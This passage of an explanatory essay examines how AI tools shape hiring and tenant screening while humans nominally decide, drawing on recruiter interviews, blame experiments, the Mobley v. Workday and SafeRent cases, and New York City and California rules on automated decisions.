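The Kentucky advice favoured leniency, where mistakes become visible, but the bookkeeper is harmed by advice to refuse, where mistakes usually stay hidden. A recruiter who follows "do not interview" will probably never have to answer for it, but if she ignores it and the new bookkeeper turns out badly, her manager can find the warning on file. Albright's reasoning implies that advice to refuse should be especially hard to resist. Her study doesn't test that, and the hiring managers in the study by Hoffman and colleagues overruled the hiring test fairly often.

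### Recruiters who believe they decide

Other reviewers feel fully responsible for decisions that software has already shaped. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in recruiting. The recruiters believed they had the final say, and often said that the AI made no decisions or that they used it only for low-level tasks.

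But those tasks included defining what a job required, writing the criteria for judging interviews and summarising what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect", because it can shape a decision before the recruiter realises she is making one.

Suppose the bookkeeper's recruiter asks a chatbot to draft the job requirements, and it adds "continuous recent experience". The recruiter finds this sensible and leaves it in. She later reads the bookkeeper's file herself, sees the three-year gap and rejects the application. The software hasn't scored, sorted or refused anyone, and the recruiter can truthfully say that she made the decision. An auditor who looked only for scores and rankings would miss the AI's influence.

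Many of the recruiters also felt they had little choice about using AI, because they needed to work faster, their managers wanted it, and applicants were using it too. Yet they reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues worry that recruiters, particularly junior ones, are losing the skills they need to oversee the software.

The interviews show why asking reviewers whether they are in control is a poor way to measure AI's effect on hiring decisions, but they can't show how many decisions would have been different without it. The researchers looked for people who already used AI, and only 19 of the 560 they first contacted took part.

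### Blame after a bad outcome

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

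One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched itself off. The pilots then made serious mistakes, which much of the later discussion focused on. Elish points out that automation had left the crew with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and then returned control to them in exactly those conditions.

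A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone, but the software had also failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, and federal investigators criticised Uber's safety practices.

A recruiter could end up in the same position. If her employer gives her a thousand ranked applications and one day to deal with them, she can't realistically correct the ranking. But if it turns out to be discriminatory, the employer can say that she had the final decision.

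Other scholars fear the opposite, that officials will use software to escape blame. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this by surveying Americans. In their scenario, a judge gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison, and the driver then kills a pedestrian. Some respondents read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised the judge, who either followed the advice or went against it.

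In the first experiment, judges who had followed an algorithm's advice to grant probation got slightly more blame than judges who had decided alone, by about 0.8 of a point on a scale from 1 to 10. Judges who had granted probation against the algorithm's advice got about 0.5 of a point more. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but that didn't reduce their blame of the judge. None of this affected whether they would vote for the judge.

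The effects were small, and a second experiment with new respondents found no significant difference in blame between judges who decided alone and those who had an algorithm's advice. It suggested that the average changes so little because reactions depend on people's trust in experts. People who trusted experts tended to blame the judge more for rejecting the advice, and people with less trust blamed the judge less. Some respondents also thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up the duty to use independent judgement, and blamed the judge more for it.

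This is consistent with Albright, because judges may expect protection that the public wouldn't give them. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who said that, because of the possible liability, he would be unlikely to go against an AI warning that a student might be suicidal. His fear could change what he does even if a court or the public would forgive him. Judges may also care more about the opinions of colleagues or local reporters than about those of the average survey respondent.

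The surveys also don't test Elish's idea directly. She writes about people with little real control, but the fictional judge had full power to send the driver to prison, so it was reasonable to blame the judge. The scenarios also all involved a disaster after a lenient decision. Nobody has to explain a wrongful exclusion that never comes to light, so the surveys are weak evidence of whom the public would blame for rejecting the bookkeeper.

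### Suing the company that made the software

Derek Mobley's case against Workday is testing whether an American court will hold a software vendor responsible for its customers' hiring decisions. Mobley is Black and over 40, and he has anxiety and depression. He sued in February 2023, alleging that Workday's screening discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs.

In its defence, Workday told Fortune (2025) that its recruiting tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. But according to Mobley's complaint, the company's website had advertised software that could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

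In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main claims against Workday to go ahead. Federal law bans discrimination by employers and their agents. Lin ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to advance. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had made a similar argument, according to *Workday AI bias suit suggests hiring lessons for employers*.

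At that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true, including his claim that he had applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. That timing made it plausible that no person had read his application.

Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the program had no part in choosing whom to hire. iTutorGroup's age limits were similar. The software applied a crude rule automatically, but the rule was clearly iTutorGroup's. A model that infers which applicants look promising gives its vendor a larger part in the decision, so responsibility can be clearer for a simple hard gate than for a sophisticated ranking.

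At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the design. Lin reasoned that if the vendor couldn't be liable either, apparently nobody would be.

The judge dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday itself meant to discriminate, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them. He can still argue disparate impact, that a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group.

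### Whether a low score is enough

The next dispute was over whether applicants can sue only if Workday's AI has rejected them. Mobley wanted to notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join his age discrimination claim. Workday replied that it doesn't recommend or screen out anybody, so there was no group of affected applicants to notify.

Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job advert and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin held that someone with a "low" label could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software could not reject her by itself. People can join the collective if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and either rejected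 it automatically or produced no recommendation that reached the employer.

For this claim, an annotation, a soft ranking and a hard gate can all cause a legal injury. The injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so an applicant who wants the court to stop the practice doesn't need to prove that she would have got the job. If the bookkeeper were over 40 and had applied through such a system, ranking 410th might be enough to let her join the lawsuit. She would probably need to prove more to win compensation, such as that she was qualified.

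Lin set a limit here too. An applicant can't join if the software sorted or screened her only by criteria the employer had chosen.

News reports on this case often cite 1.1 billion rejected applications. The figure comes from Workday, which used it to argue that the group was too large to notify. It includes applications that employers' own staff rejected using Workday's platform, so it doesn't measure how many people the AI marked down.

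### The case by the end of 2026

In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. She refused to dismiss a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as proxies for disability. A model that marks people down for gaps could penalize disability without any health records, because illness is one reason people stop working. Such a model can't distinguish those gaps from the bookkeeper's, which has a different cause.

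On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue as a class, on behalf of everyone in their position. They allege, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, so the software may learn to prefer similar applicants. Workday disputes this.

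Workday answered on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three features at issue and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It argues that because recruiters and hiring managers reject the applicants, a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent.

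The company also wants Lin to break up the age discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged didn't include it.

These are serious objections, and someone whose application the AI never processed has no claim against Workday. Workday also argues that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker, because most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs say employers received 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made 27 million job offers, or about eight offers for every 100 applications. If a biased feature halved a group's chance of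 an offer from 8 to 4 per cent, the group's failure rate would rise only from 92 to 96 per cent, and applicants' accounts of rejection and silence would look much the same.

Lin will hear both of Workday's requests and the plaintiffs' on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminates.

If applicants had to sue job by job, Mobley would need to find out which features each of more than 100 employers had switched on and how its recruiters had used the results. Few people could afford that for one lost job. But a vendor liable for every customer's decisions may have to pay for practices it can't see. It may not know, for example, whether an employer ignores the "low" labels or rejects everyone who gets one.

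Employers can't rely on blaming the vendor. A lawyer quoted by Sellers says the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has made clear that employers are liable for their vendors' mistakes. Connecticut law goes further and has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

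### A settlement that removed the score

A Massachusetts housing case shows how a landlord and a vendor can each hold the other responsible. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat. The management company used a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, and turned her down. She sent references showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. The company replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome".

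Louis and another applicant sued. They argued that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored the voucher, which guarantees the landlord a large part of the rent. They said this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. SafeRent, which produced the score, replied that landlords made the decisions, but the landlord's agent said it couldn't change the result. In 2023 a federal judge allowed the main housing discrimination claim against SafeRent to proceed, even though it wasn't the landlord.

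The parties settled, and the judge gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay about $2.3 million. It also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a score or an "accept" or "decline" recommendation for applicants with vouchers, unless an independent organisation had first checked the scoring model for fairness. Landlords can still get the underlying credit and eviction records.

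These terms are unusual because they restrict the form of the output. SafeRent can supply the facts but can't combine them into a verdict, so a landlord has to read the records and decide. That should reduce deference to the score and makes it harder for a landlord to say the software decided. The terms may not produce fairer decisions, because a landlord can put just as much weight on a poor credit history and overlook the voucher. The settlement also doesn't bind any other company, because it isn't a ruling.

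### Laws that depend on a human being involved

Some laws apply to software only if people play a small enough part in the decision. An organisation can avoid the duties these laws impose by giving a person a larger part, or by saying that it has.

New York City began enforcing its bias audit law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. Employers must publish a summary of the yearly audit and tell candidates that they use an automated tool. But the law doesn't cover a score or ranking that carries too little weight in the employer's decision. An employer whose recruiter reads only the top of a ranked list could describe the score as one factor among several and decide that the law doesn't apply, and nobody outside the company can easily check whether that's right.

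Few employers have published the required audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers chose the word "null" because a missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition. Publishing is also risky, since rejected applicants could use an audit with poor results as evidence in a lawsuit.

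The city hasn't done much to find out which explanation is right. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's auditors called the city's helpline to test how it handled questions about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls didn't reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Mills notes that fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but they don't deter employers that expect no one to check.

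California's privacy agency has tried to define human involvement more strictly. Its rules on automated decisions apply when a business uses software to make decisions without human involvement in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and education. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Where the rules apply, the business must notify people before using the technology, give them access to information about how it works and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

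A recruiter who clicks "reject" on 640 unopened files would fail that test. But until a regulator investigates, the business itself judges whether its reviewers pass, and it has a strong incentive to conclude that they do. Earlier drafts would also have covered software that was a key factor in a human decision, but the agency dropped that wording in 2025 after businesses objected. There is no evidence yet on compliance because the duties haven't started.

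By contrast, California's employment discrimination rules have since October 2025 covered any computer process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making". The table applies the three sets of rules to a sorted list of 1,000 applicants from which the recruiter reads 360 files.

| Rules | Does the recruiter's involvement take the list outside the rules? |
|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, if the score doesn't outweigh other criteria or overrule her conclusions |
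| California's privacy rules | Probably for the 360 applicants whose files she reviews, but probably not for the other 640 |
| California's employment rules | No |

Under the employment rules, an employer is responsible for unlawful discrimination whether or not a recruiter confirmed the result, so it gains nothing from a reviewer in name only. However, the rules don't give every applicant a right to human review, and they help only people who can show discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. A bookkeeper who lost her chance at a job because a model misread a gap in her CV may have no claim.

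The rules also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years. Those records could help applicants more than a recruiter's assurance that she made the decision herself. If they show that nobody ranked below 360th ever got an interview, the employer will have to explain why.
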